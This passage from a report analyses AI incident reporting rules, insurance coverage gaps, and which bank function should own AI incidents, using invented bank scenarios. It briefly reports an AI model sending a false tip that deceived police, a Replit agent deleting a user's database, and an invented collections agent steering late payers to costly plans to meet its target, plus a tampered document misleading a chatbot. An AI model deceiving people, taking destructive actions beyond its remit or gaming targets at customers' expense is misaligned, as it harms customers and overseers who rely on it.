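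The 2026 amendment adds a rule for choosing between authorities. When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, its incident reports generally go to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the national authority. Exceptions include some systems provided by financial institutions. If a national authority suspects that a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has four months to agree or give reasons for refusing.

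A firm could copy the principle by requiring any department that declines an incident to say so and give its reasons. Four months is too long to wait when a chatbot is still misleading customers, so the deadline might be one day.

### Near misses and small harms

The AI Act does not require reports of near misses, and SB 53 rarely does. For example, none of the four laws would have required Anthropic to report the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. The tip caused no injury and exposed no personal data, and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. Authorities that hear only about serious harm lose the chance to warn other firms about a fault while it is still easy to fix.

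A law can require a report before harm occurs. Under the GDPR, a firm may have to report stolen customer records before anybody misuses them, because the test is whether people are at risk. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, under which a few events, such as a model helping someone with a chemical or biological weapon, would require a report whether or not harm followed. They argue that a developer can see its model give such help but not what the user does next. International health rules already work this way, since a country must report a single case of smallpox.

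Thresholds also miss harms that are small individually but large in total. Gomez and colleagues tried their own eight-part test on ten incidents. Five qualified for international escalation and two for an alert, while three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. One of the five was the mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Each image might score only two or three on a five-point severity scale, so an authority that assessed the images one at a time would escalate none.

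The test caught the deepfakes because it allowed incidents with a shared cause to be counted together, as DORA does. But the paper also reports that the deepfakes stayed below level four, the threshold for escalation, in every category of harm, so the result must have depended partly on judgement. The ten incidents were also chosen to cover particular dangers, so they cannot show how often real laws would miss a case. The argument about adding up small harms is convincing without the test, since the invented bank's €45,000 loss was missed for the same arithmetical reason.

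For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring the rate and escalating when it changes. Banks already expect some card fraud every week and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A bank could similarly expect its chatbot to give 40 wrong answers a week and require somebody to investigate if the number passed 60.

The main argument against wider reporting is that it would swamp the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues accept that it could, particularly if staff have to read every report. Suppose an authority supervises 1,000 firms, each with one serious incident and 50 near misses a year. Reporting everything would increase the total from 1,000 reports to 51,000. At an hour each, reading them would take about 30 full-time staff instead of fewer than one. The serious reports would also be harder to find, and firms would have less time for repairs because they would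 be filling in forms.

That is a good reason not to require a full report of every near miss, but a weak reason not to count them. If each firm sent a short quarterly total, the authority would receive 4,000 brief returns as well as the 1,000 serious reports, and could ask for details when a total rose sharply. The counts would be poor at first because firms would disagree about what a near miss is. A firm with good monitoring would also look worse than one that noticed nothing, so authorities would have to avoid penalising high numbers.

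### Plans for a single reporting portal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online portal for incident reports under several EU laws, including DORA and the GDPR. A firm would enter the information once, and the portal would send it to the right authorities. The Commission also proposed to limit GDPR reports to breaches likely to put people at high risk, and to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

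The portal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on the wider package. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) confirms that the package includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council must now agree a final text with the European Parliament.

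A portal would make the worst version of the chatbot incident easier to report, but it would not settle whether the mildest version is reportable, because each law would keep its own trigger. The Commission's original list of laws also left out the AI Act, so a bank whose credit-scoring system discriminated might still need to file a separate report. A single form would also help inside the bank, because somebody would have to gather the facts from every department to fill it in.

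### How insurance policies divide a loss

Insurers sort losses by type of harm and cause. Four types of policy matter most for AI incidents at a bank. The table shows how their typical wording would apply to the tampered document and to the fake video call at Arup, whose actual insurance is not public.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Tampered document | Arup fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Costs of data breaches, attacks and system failures | Probably the security work | Doubtful without cover for impersonation, since no system was compromised |
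| Professional liability | Clients' claims over mistakes in the firm's services | Perhaps the savers' claims | No, because no client made a claim |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | No, because nobody stole money | Possibly, though the employee made the transfers himself |
| General liability | Injury, damage to property and a few other harms, such as defamation | No | No |

Most policies have a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears. When a loss is split between policies, deductibles can have the same effect as the bank's internal thresholds. Suppose the chatbot attack had cost a hundred times as much, with €1.2 million in refunds, €1.8 million in security work and €1.5 million in supplier costs. The bank claims the refunds under its professional liability policy and the security work under its cyber policy, and neither policy covers the supplier costs. If each policy has a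 €2 million deductible, the bank receives nothing. A combined policy with one €2 million deductible would pay €1 million, because the refunds and security work total €3 million.

Insurers handle overlaps better than most firms do. Many policies have an "other insurance" clause, which determines who pays first when two policies cover the same loss. If each clause requires the other insurer to pay first, American courts often make the insurers share the cost. The customer may have to wait, but the overlap seldom leaves them without cover.

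### Silent cover

An insurance policy is "silent" on a risk that it neither covers nor excludes by name. Silence can benefit the customer. A policy that covers all damage except what it lists may cover a danger nobody considered when writing it, in which case the insurer has accepted a risk without charging for it.

In June 2017, malware known as NotPetya spread around the world and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The policies did not exclude cyber-attacks, but they did exclude war, and the insurers relied on that exclusion because several governments blamed Russia for the malware. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, an appeal court agreed in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

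In 2019, Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market to make clear whether each policy covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in 2020. Many insurers added cyber exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. This made the cover clearer but created a new gap. If hackers make a furnace overheat and it burns down a factory, the property policy may exclude the fire because a cyber-attack caused it, and the cyber policy may exclude it because the harm was physical.

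Kenneally (2025) argues in *Artificial Insurance*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), that the insurance industry now has a "silent AI" problem, in which policies may cover AI risks that insurers did not assess. A general liability policy may cover an injury caused by an AI system, and a policy for company directors may cover their failure to supervise one. Many customers may also use the same AI model, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

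### AI exclusions and dedicated AI policies

Insurers have begun to state whether their policies cover AI harms. Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar harms arising out of generative AI. A narrower version keeps cover for injury and property damage. General liability policies rarely covered purely financial losses, so these exclusions would make little difference to the savers in the chatbot case. They would matter much more to a company whose chatbot defamed someone or gave advice that led to an injury.

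The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this could exclude a claim over bad financial advice because the adviser used AI to draft the covering letter. In November 2025, news outlets reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. An approved exclusion affects a customer only if the insurer puts it in that customer's policy.

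These exclusions depend on definitions, as the American bank regulators' carve-out does, but the incentives are reversed. A bank may want to say that a tool is not generative AI so that its insurance still applies, and an insurer will have reason to say that it is. A firm could even tell its insurer that a system is ordinary software after telling its supervisor that it is AI.

Dedicated AI insurance exists but is limited. Kenneally's 2025 survey lists performance guarantees from Munich Re and Armilla AI, additions to cyber policies from AXA XL and Coalition, and policies from Hiscox and QBE that explicitly cover some AI risks. Relm, Vouch and Munich Re sold narrow policies to startups, and new companies such as Testudo were designing AI-specific insurance.

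A performance guarantee pays when a system does worse than promised, so the customer doesn't have to prove there was an attack. But a guarantee based on average accuracy may not cover a failure concentrated in one type of question. Suppose an insurer guarantees that a chatbot will answer 95% of questions correctly, and the chatbot normally gets 98% right. If 2% of questions are about closing an account early and an attacker makes all of those answers wrong, accuracy falls to about 96%. The insurer pays nothing, even though every saver who asked about closing an account early was misled.

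### How large the insurance gap is

Kenneally compared seven common types of insurance policy with 15 kinds of AI risk. Cyber insurance gave the best protection, especially for data breaches and security weaknesses. The largest gaps were for discrimination, harmful outputs, and actions AI systems took without human oversight. Cyber insurers rarely pay for such actions unless security has failed. Kenneally gives the example of the Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

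The finding on discrimination needs qualifying. Kenneally writes that conventional policies typically exclude it, but also says that employment practices insurance covers employees' discrimination claims, including some that involve algorithms. The gap is probably larger for a bank's customers, such as loan applicants, than for its staff. The seven types also leave out crime insurance, the first policy that a firm in Arup's position would check.

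Kenneally also took 11 security measures that cyber insurers often require, such as backups, and rated each from 0 to 3 for its effect on each AI threat. Protection against a threat is the total of its ratings divided by the maximum of 33, and the gap is the shortfall from full protection. The average gap was about 78%, so the average total was about 7 out of 33.

This method exaggerates the gap. If one measure stopped a threat almost completely and the other ten were irrelevant, protection would be 3 out of 33, or 9%, and the gap would be 91%. The formula counts backups as failing to prevent discrimination, which nobody expects them to do. The ranking of threats is more useful than the percentage. Discrimination and copyright infringement scored badly because insurers' usual requirements were designed to keep intruders out.

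The ratings rely on policy wording and expert judgement, because there was almost no claims data. Kenneally did not measure whether other experts would give the same ratings, and acknowledges that some will be wrong for particular policies. Wording is a reasonable guide to what an insurer intends, but the Merck case shows that a court may read it differently.

Better evidence would be a real loss that every relevant insurer refused to cover, followed by rulings that they were entitled to refuse. A single refusal proves little, because the customer may have reported the loss late or another policy may have paid. Published rulings of this kind on AI losses are hard to find, partly because many insurance disputes end in private settlements.

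Earlier email frauds show what such evidence looks like. In 2018 an American appeal court held that the software company Medidata's crime insurance covered the almost $4.8 million its staff had sent to a thief posing as its president. In 2016 another appeal court had ruled against the oil company Apache, whose staff had paid a thief posing as a supplier, because the court found the email only incidental to the loss. The policies and facts differed, but together the cases showed firms that impersonation fraud might not be covered. Many insurers now sell specific cover for it, often with a low limit.

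Without waiting for a court to rule, a firm can describe a hypothetical incident to its insurers, such as a chatbot that misleads savers but has not been hacked, and ask in writing which policy would cover it. The answers may not bind the insurers, but if each of them names another insurer's policy, the firm has found a likely gap before it has a loss to claim.

Insurers might also influence who owns AI risks. Kenneally credits them with speeding up the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, by making it a condition of cyber insurance. The paper recommends that they similarly require a written framework that assigns roles and responsibilities for AI. An insurer can check from outside whether a firm uses a second login step, but may not be able to tell from a written list of owners who would respond to a problem outside working hours.

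## Which function should own AI incidents

An insurer can ask a firm to list who owns its AI risks, but the firm has to decide whom to name. Some banks assign AI to the model risk team, while others assign it to senior leadership or a new department. British law makes individual managers answerable whichever function is chosen.

### What banks do now

Risk.net, a trade publication for risk managers, found "fragmented accountability for AI risk" in its 2026 *Operational Risk* benchmarking study of 61 banks, most of which did not have enough controls to contain that risk. Its *Model Risk* study of 44 banks, also from 2026, found that most had set up AI governance committees alongside their model risk teams, and that ownership was fragmented there too.

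Risk.net's public summaries do not quantify the fragmentation. "Fragmented" could mean that three functions share the work under a clear rule or that nobody knows who leads, and only the second is an ownership gap.

A third of the 44 banks kept no logs for their generative AI models. A log records what people asked a system and what it answered. Without one, a bank that learns its chatbot misled one customer can't easily find any others it misled. Few of the banks reviewed their logs systematically.

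*The 2026 ProSight CRO Outlook Survey* (Devlin and Knox, 2025) surveyed 142 chief risk officers and their equivalents, mostly in the United States and Canada. Only 12% called their AI governance and approval framework "highly developed", although 54% said their institution already had AI in production. The share answering "highly developed" was 17% at banks with at least $50 billion in assets and 10% at smaller ones, but only about nine people in each group gave that answer, so the difference could easily be chance. The survey is also more than a year old, and a demanding risk officer may give a good framework a low mark.

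The situation is similar outside banking. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm at their organisation. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know.

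Some of that 20% may work for firms that have named an owner but haven't told them. But staff who don't know who the owner is will be slow to report an incident. Even the most common answer, the board, is of limited use during an incident, because someone else has to switch the system off.

Better evidence may exist in private. ORX (2026) surveyed more than 30 financial institutions about AI governance, including accountability, but shares the results only with members and subscribers.

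### The model risk team

Lloyds Banking Group, one of Britain's largest banks, has given its model risk office ultimate responsibility for the roll-out of AI systems. Risk.net's *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk* quotes Suzanne Brink, the group's head of responsible AI, as saying this puts "true accountability with our second line".

A model risk team already keeps an inventory, tests systems before anyone relies on them and checks them afterwards, so the bank doesn't have to build these processes from scratch. If the team must accept all AI, it can't turn a chatbot away for producing sentences, as the team at the bank with the £20 fee did. The arrangement also reduces the shirking that comes with overlapping responsibilities, because compliance and information security both know that the model risk team leads.

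But "roll-out" suggests approving and introducing a system, and may not cover what happens if the system starts misleading savers six months later. Risk.net's study of 44 banks found that many had no documented plan for the failure of their most important models. Even some large lenders tested models thoroughly before use but improvised escalation afterwards. A model risk team could therefore be a poor owner for handling incidents, even if it is a good one for preventing them.

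The arrangement also covers only the bank's own AI. It would exclude a fake video call like the one at Arup, because the AI belonged to the criminals. Responsibility for the tampered document would be disputed, because the chatbot is AI but the folder it reads is ordinary storage that another department controls.

Putting the second line in charge of the roll-out of AI also makes it less independent, because its normal role is to challenge decisions that others make. Internal audit may then be the only function left to challenge the roll-out. Banks already disagree about a related idea, the "1.5 line of defence", which moves risk staff closer to the business. According to *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence*, some banks say it responds faster to risk, while supervisors remain divided.

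The other drawback is time, because model risk teams in the 44-bank study had a growing AI workload and flat resources. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that validations rose by more than 10% in a year, and that about 80% of banks expect more models to need validation in the next. McKinsey sells advice on this problem, but its figures agree with Risk.net's.

Small increases in demand add up if a team doesn't grow. Suppose a team can complete 120 reviews a year and has been receiving exactly 120. If demand grows by 10% a year, the team is 12 reviews behind after one year and 37 behind after two, almost a third of a year's work. Any incident that needs the same people makes the queue longer. The team could recover some time by spending less on lower-risk models, which the banks told Risk.net receive too much review.

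### Oversight at enterprise level

WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* reports that some banks, including Lloyds, treat AI as a model risk for specialists to manage, while others treat it as an enterprise risk that senior leaders oversee for the whole firm.

Many in the second camp would probably call AI a "driver" of existing risks such as fraud, meaning that it makes them more likely or more expensive, rather than a risk type of its own. AI entered Risk.net's annual poll of the top operational risks in fifth place in 2026, and *Top 10 op risks* reports that firms were split over whether to treat it as a driver or a standalone risk. *Op Risk Benchmarking* (2026) adds that people voted in the weeks before Anthropic unveiled its Claude Mythos model, which had been exposing decades-old security flaws. AI might rank higher if the poll were held today.

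The case for the driver view is that experts on each kind of harm already exist. A payments team, for example, already knows how to stop a fraudulent transfer. ISACA argues on similar grounds that firms should handle AI within existing work, such as incident response and supplier checks, rather than separately. The OCC's framework for examiners also keeps AI within existing risk categories.

Enterprise oversight is good at finding losses split across departments. A central team that can search every department's records for an AI flag could have found all three parts of the €45,000 chatbot loss.

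Central oversight is much weaker when no department has recorded anything. When the recruitment assistant left out applicants' reasons for career breaks, the problem fitted no function's definition, so a central team would find no entry for it. Senior leaders could still assign the problem to someone if they heard about it, but overseeing a category does not by itself make anyone responsible for dealing with an incident.

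Referring AI incidents to senior leaders creates a new boundary between incidents important enough for them and everything else. A large bank's leaders would not normally discuss a €45,000 loss, nor should they. Somebody below them needs the authority to act, so the bank still has to decide which function should own the incident.

Committees are also slow. If a chatbot misleads ten savers a day and the AI committee meets every four weeks, a fault that starts the day after a meeting will affect about 270 savers before the next meeting. These committees have had little practice, too. CIO Dive quotes JoAnn Stonier of Mastercard as saying they only really got going at the end of 2023 or the start of 2024.

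Enterprise oversight avoids the cost of a new department, but the central team still has to do the work. *Enterprise Risk*, Risk.net's study of 52 banks, found that these teams were taking on new threats, including AI, while most reported flat or falling headcount.

### A separate AI risk category

A bank could instead make AI its own risk category, owned by a permanent function. This is close to the response Hsu calls "separate".

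A function with its own staff and budget can build up experience. If a bank splits 40 AI incidents a year across five functions, each handles eight and may not recognise that they have a common cause. A single AI function handles all 40, and doesn't have to wait until there are enough incidents to justify a category. Star criticised that rule for putting rare but serious cases under "other".

Banks have created specialist teams for broad subjects before. An earlier Risk.net survey found that 91% had one for resilience, which means keeping services running through disruptions to computers, suppliers or buildings. Many banks also have some of the people an AI function would need. CIO Dive reports that 33 of the 50 banks tracked by the research firm Evident had filled executive-level AI positions.

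Deciding which incidents involve AI is difficult. A saver might get a wrong answer from a chatbot, from an employee who misread a leaflet, or from an employee who read out a suggestion from an AI assistant. The chatbot's mistake goes to the AI function and the misread leaflet goes to compliance. The third case could go to either, although the saver has the same complaint in all three.

People may not know at first that AI was involved. Arup's employee thought he was talking to his colleagues. A bank that waits for proof of AI before it assigns the incident an owner will lose the first few days, which are often the most important.

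A function that owned all AI incidents would also see its caseload grow as AI spreads. One large North American bank told Risk.net that it had reviewed and deployed "over 1,000" AI applications. If a bank has 1,000 incidents a year and 5% involve AI, the function handles 50 cases. If that share rises to 60%, it handles 600, and the bank has in effect built a second operational risk team. Splitting the larger workload by type of harm would then recreate the old boundaries between risk categories.

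An AI function with its own register and the usual €20,000 threshold would add another place where a loss can go unnoticed, bringing the invented bank's total from three registers to four. To avoid this, the bank would need to give the function a much lower threshold or put every department on one shared record.

Banks have also disagreed about how to classify "change risk", which comes with large projects such as replacing a payments system. Risk.net found that more than half manage it as an operational risk, while some treat it as a cause of other risks. Banks manage these projects despite the disagreement, so a bank probably doesn't have to settle how to classify AI risk before it decides which function should respond to AI incidents.

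### A default owner

A bank can also keep its existing categories and make one function the default owner of every AI incident, so that incidents the categories miss still have an owner. That function keeps each incident until another function accepts it in writing. Hospitals do something similar when an emergency department stays responsible for a patient until a ward agrees to take over.

The rule has five parts:

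1. Staff report any suspected AI incident to one desk, which opens a single record whatever the size of the loss.
2. The desk owns the incident from that moment and has the authority to limit the harm.
3. Another function becomes the owner only when a named person there accepts in writing. Silence counts as a refusal, and a refusal must include a reason.
4. If two functions accept, a rule written in advance decides which one leads.
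5. Nobody closes the record until the desk has checked that no task is left over.

The rule gives every reported incident exactly one owner at all times, even if the bank's definitions are poor. If no function accepts the incident, the default owner keeps it. If one accepts, that function takes over, and if several accept, the tie-break determines which one does. Incidents that staff don't notice or report still have no owner.

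The operational risk team is the natural choice to own AI incidents at a bank, since it already owns the broadest risk category and keeps the loss data. This need not conflict with the claim that the business unit always owns the risk. The savings department can remain responsible for using the chatbot while the operational risk team makes sure somebody deals with the incident.

Staff still have to distinguish AI incidents from other problems, but mistakes matter less. If they report an ordinary software fault by accident, the desk passes it to the technology department. A function can now accept a task without accepting the incident, so the form has to state which one it is accepting.

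The main danger is that functions that can refuse incidents without consequence may refuse all of them. The desk that owns incidents by default then becomes a separate AI function without the staff to handle them. Suppose the desk receives 200 reports a year and spends 20 hours on each incident it keeps. If other functions accept 80% of them, the desk keeps 40, which take 800 hours, or about half of one person's working year. If they accept only 30%, the desk keeps 140, which take 2,800 hours.

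The bank could discourage dumping by charging the desk's time to the function whose remit comes closest, or by letting a senior executive assign any incident that no function has accepted after a week. It could also publish how often each function refuses incidents. A list of the reasons for refusal would also show where the bank's definitions leave gaps.

No bank appears to have published results from such a rule, so the case for it rests on reasoning, not a record of success.

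### The chatbot incident under the default-owner rule

Here is how the invented bank might have dealt with the tampered document if its operational risk team had been the default owner.

1. **Monday, 9 a.m.** A contact-centre employee takes the third complaint about an early-closure penalty and notices that all three savers had asked the chatbot. She reports it. The operational risk team opens a record with one number, and its duty manager now owns the incident.
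2. **Monday, 10 a.m.** The duty manager stops the chatbot from answering questions about closing accounts and sends them to staff instead. He does not yet know why the answers are wrong, and doesn't need to.
3. **Monday, 11 a.m.** He asks four functions to accept or refuse by noon on Tuesday. All four refuse. Compliance has counted only €600 in refunds, information security has seen no attack, vendor management has found no breach of contract, and model risk does not cover systems that produce text.
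4. **Tuesday afternoon.** The duty manager is still the owner. He asks information security to inspect the documents that the chatbot reads, which it can do without accepting the incident. It finds the tampered document on Wednesday and removes it. He then checks whether the bank has to notify its supervisor.
5. **The following week.** Each department charges its costs to the record number. The total reaches €45,000.
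6. **The same week.** The bank's tie-break gives the lead to compliance whenever customers lose money. The duty manager sends the record back with the new total, and a compliance manager accepts it in writing, along with a list of unfinished tasks. Ownership passes when she accepts, not when he presses "send".
7. **Week three.** Compliance searches the chatbot's logs for savers who received the wrong answer and never complained. It repays them another €12,000, and the recorded loss rises to €57,000.
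8. **Week eight.** Compliance asks to close the record. The operational risk team checks that the savers have their money, that only two named employees can add documents to the folder, and that someone regularly tests the chatbot's answers about closing accounts. It enters one loss in the bank's data set and closes the record.

The four functions were defined as narrowly as before, and all of them first refused for the same sorts of reasons that had left the original incident without an owner. This time, their refusals did not end the matter. If compliance had refused again in the second week, the duty manager would have had to find the silent savers himself, and might have done it less well.

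Several steps depend on preparations that many firms have not made. The duty manager could stop the wrong answers within an hour because he had the authority and knew how. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 12% said it had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI.

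A Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American banking professionals also supports this, though less strongly than American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, suggests. The survey asked which area of AI risk a bank was least prepared for; 34% chose shutdown procedures and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. This doesn't show that 72% of banks lack such procedures, because a bank's weakest area may still be adequate.

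The article is more useful on shutdown plans. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, says a bank should decide in advance who may stop the system, what should prompt them to do so, what will replace it, and who will tell customers and the regulator. In the chatbot case, the third similar complaint prompted the duty manager to act, and contact centre staff took over the blocked questions.

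Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns in the same article that switching off an AI system in the middle of payments or fraud checks can cause another incident. He recommends graduated controls, from slowing a system down to stopping it completely. The duty manager's partial block is one such control, since customers with questions about their cards could still use the chatbot.

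Step seven needs logs, but a third of the banks in Risk.net's model risk study did not keep them for generative AI. Without logs, compliance would have to write to every saver who closed an account early during the period, including many who never used the chatbot.

### Whether one owner can know enough

A single owner for all AI incidents would face problems in computer security, consumer law, statistics and contracts, and no ordinary team is good at all of these. McKinsey's *How financial institutions can improve their governance of gen AI* says some parts of a generative AI system need only the model risk team's scrutiny, while others need a joint review with other risk teams. If several teams have to examine a system before launch, one team is unlikely to be able to fix everything that goes wrong with it later.

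Coordinating and fixing can be separate duties. The duty manager in the example made sure that somebody found the tampered document and that somebody decided what the savers were owed, but he did neither himself. He kept a single record and remained responsible for whatever was left. Similarly, a general contractor can coordinate work on a building site without being able to wire the house.

This reply works well for the default-owner rule, which assumes other functions will do most of the specialist work, but less well for a model risk team or an AI function that is supposed to prevent, handle and learn from every incident itself.

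A coordinator still needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer. On Monday, information security told the duty manager it had seen no attack. A less experienced manager might have accepted this and blamed the chatbot, leaving the tampered document in the folder. In a real case, Knight Capital's technology team made the company's losses worse by removing the new code from working servers, and a coordinator without technical training could not have known this was a mistake. But a coordinator with the authority to disconnect the router could have stopped the losses without knowing their cause.

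So the coordinator needs authority more than technical skill. If information security can ignore the request to inspect the folder, the duty manager is an owner in name only, as the contact centre would have been. The coordinator needs the right to assign urgent tasks to other functions, with deadlines, and someone senior to call when they refuse.

### Senior managers answerable by law

DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* describes Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime as a system of individual accountability, under which regulated financial firms must allocate defined responsibilities to named senior managers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforce the regime.

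The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains how the UK's accountability rules for senior managers in financial firms apply to AI. The regulators can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in their part of the business. The rules include no dedicated senior manager role for AI, and the regulators told MPs that none is needed. In many firms the focus will be on the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, and the chief risk officer. But any manager whose area uses AI can be accountable for what it does there, including those in charge of loan applications or complaints.

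This approach has the advantage of assigning responsibility by area of business instead of by type of risk. The chatbot incident might fall outside every function's definition, but it still happened in the savings business, and a manager is responsible for that business. Addleshaw Goddard think the manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the people in charge of IT and risk. The regime's personal penalties also give managers a reason to find out what their AI systems are doing.

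The regime also partly addresses Matthias's worry about unfair blame, because a manager is responsible only for taking reasonable steps. It is less clear what those steps are. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after good test results, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts customers' wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but thinks the point is arguable under the present rules.

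With 10,000 customers, that 5% is 500 people. They need somebody to correct the decisions and compensate them whether or not the manager did anything wrong. The regime determines who may have to answer to a regulator, often long after the event, but it does not assign anyone to repair the damage in the meantime.

The new boundaries are between managers. One manager may have approved a tool while another is responsible for its performance, and a third, in a different part of the firm, may be the only one who understands it. Several can be accountable at once, so their responsibilities overlap. The firm can reduce this overlap by using the responsibility map that the regime already requires, and Addleshaw Goddard suggest considering where AI problems should go on it.

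Opinion on whether the senior managers regime is sufficient has changed. Respondents to a discussion paper on AI said that the regime and existing governance were enough, according to the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023). In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers.

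The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), list governance and accountability among the FCA publication's three main subjects. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects.

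In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers even when an AI agent acts.

Officials elsewhere have taken a similar position on the "human in the loop", a person who checks an AI system's work. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important than this check. Their caution seems reasonable, because banks often don't know how well the checking works. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five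 banks uses tools to monitor it formally. An employee who approves 200 chatbot answers a day also can't take responsibility for the chatbot as a whole.

MPs heard evidence that uncertainty about personal liability may be discouraging some firms from adopting AI, and that some managers struggle to assess the risks of opaque tools. Training and expert advice cost money, and a supplier's closed system may be impossible to examine in detail. Personal penalties could also give managers a reason to say an incident is somebody else's responsibility. The regime applies only to regulated financial firms in Britain, though any company could draw up a similar responsibility map.

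### Four incidents under the five arrangements

The next table shows who would probably own four incidents under each arrangement. The recruitment assistant and the agent that steered late payers towards expensive repayment plans are the invented cases from earlier. The fake call is a fraud like Arup's, but at a bank.

| Arrangement | Tampered document | Recruitment assistant | Repayment agent | Fake video call |
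|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk team | Model risk team | Model risk team, if it must accept all AI | Model risk team, though its tests would find no fault | Fraud or payments team |
| Enterprise oversight | Existing functions, with the costs added up centrally | Nobody, unless senior leaders assign it | Nobody, unless senior leaders assign it | Fraud or payments team |
| Separate AI function | AI function | AI function | AI function | Disputed |
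| Default owner | Operational risk team, then compliance | Operational risk team, until another function accepts it | Operational risk team, until another function accepts it | Operational risk team, then the fraud team |
| UK senior managers | Manager responsible for savings | Whoever's area includes recruitment | Manager responsible for collections | Manager responsible for payments |

The repayment agent is the hardest case because most of these arrangements require someone to notice a problem first. The customers agreed to their plans and have no obvious reason to complain, and the agent met its target, so it would not trigger an error report.

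British law has an advantage here because, where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, senior managers must "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The manager in charge of collections therefore has a reason to check how much interest customers end up paying, and could not defend the result by saying that the agent followed the bank's instructions.
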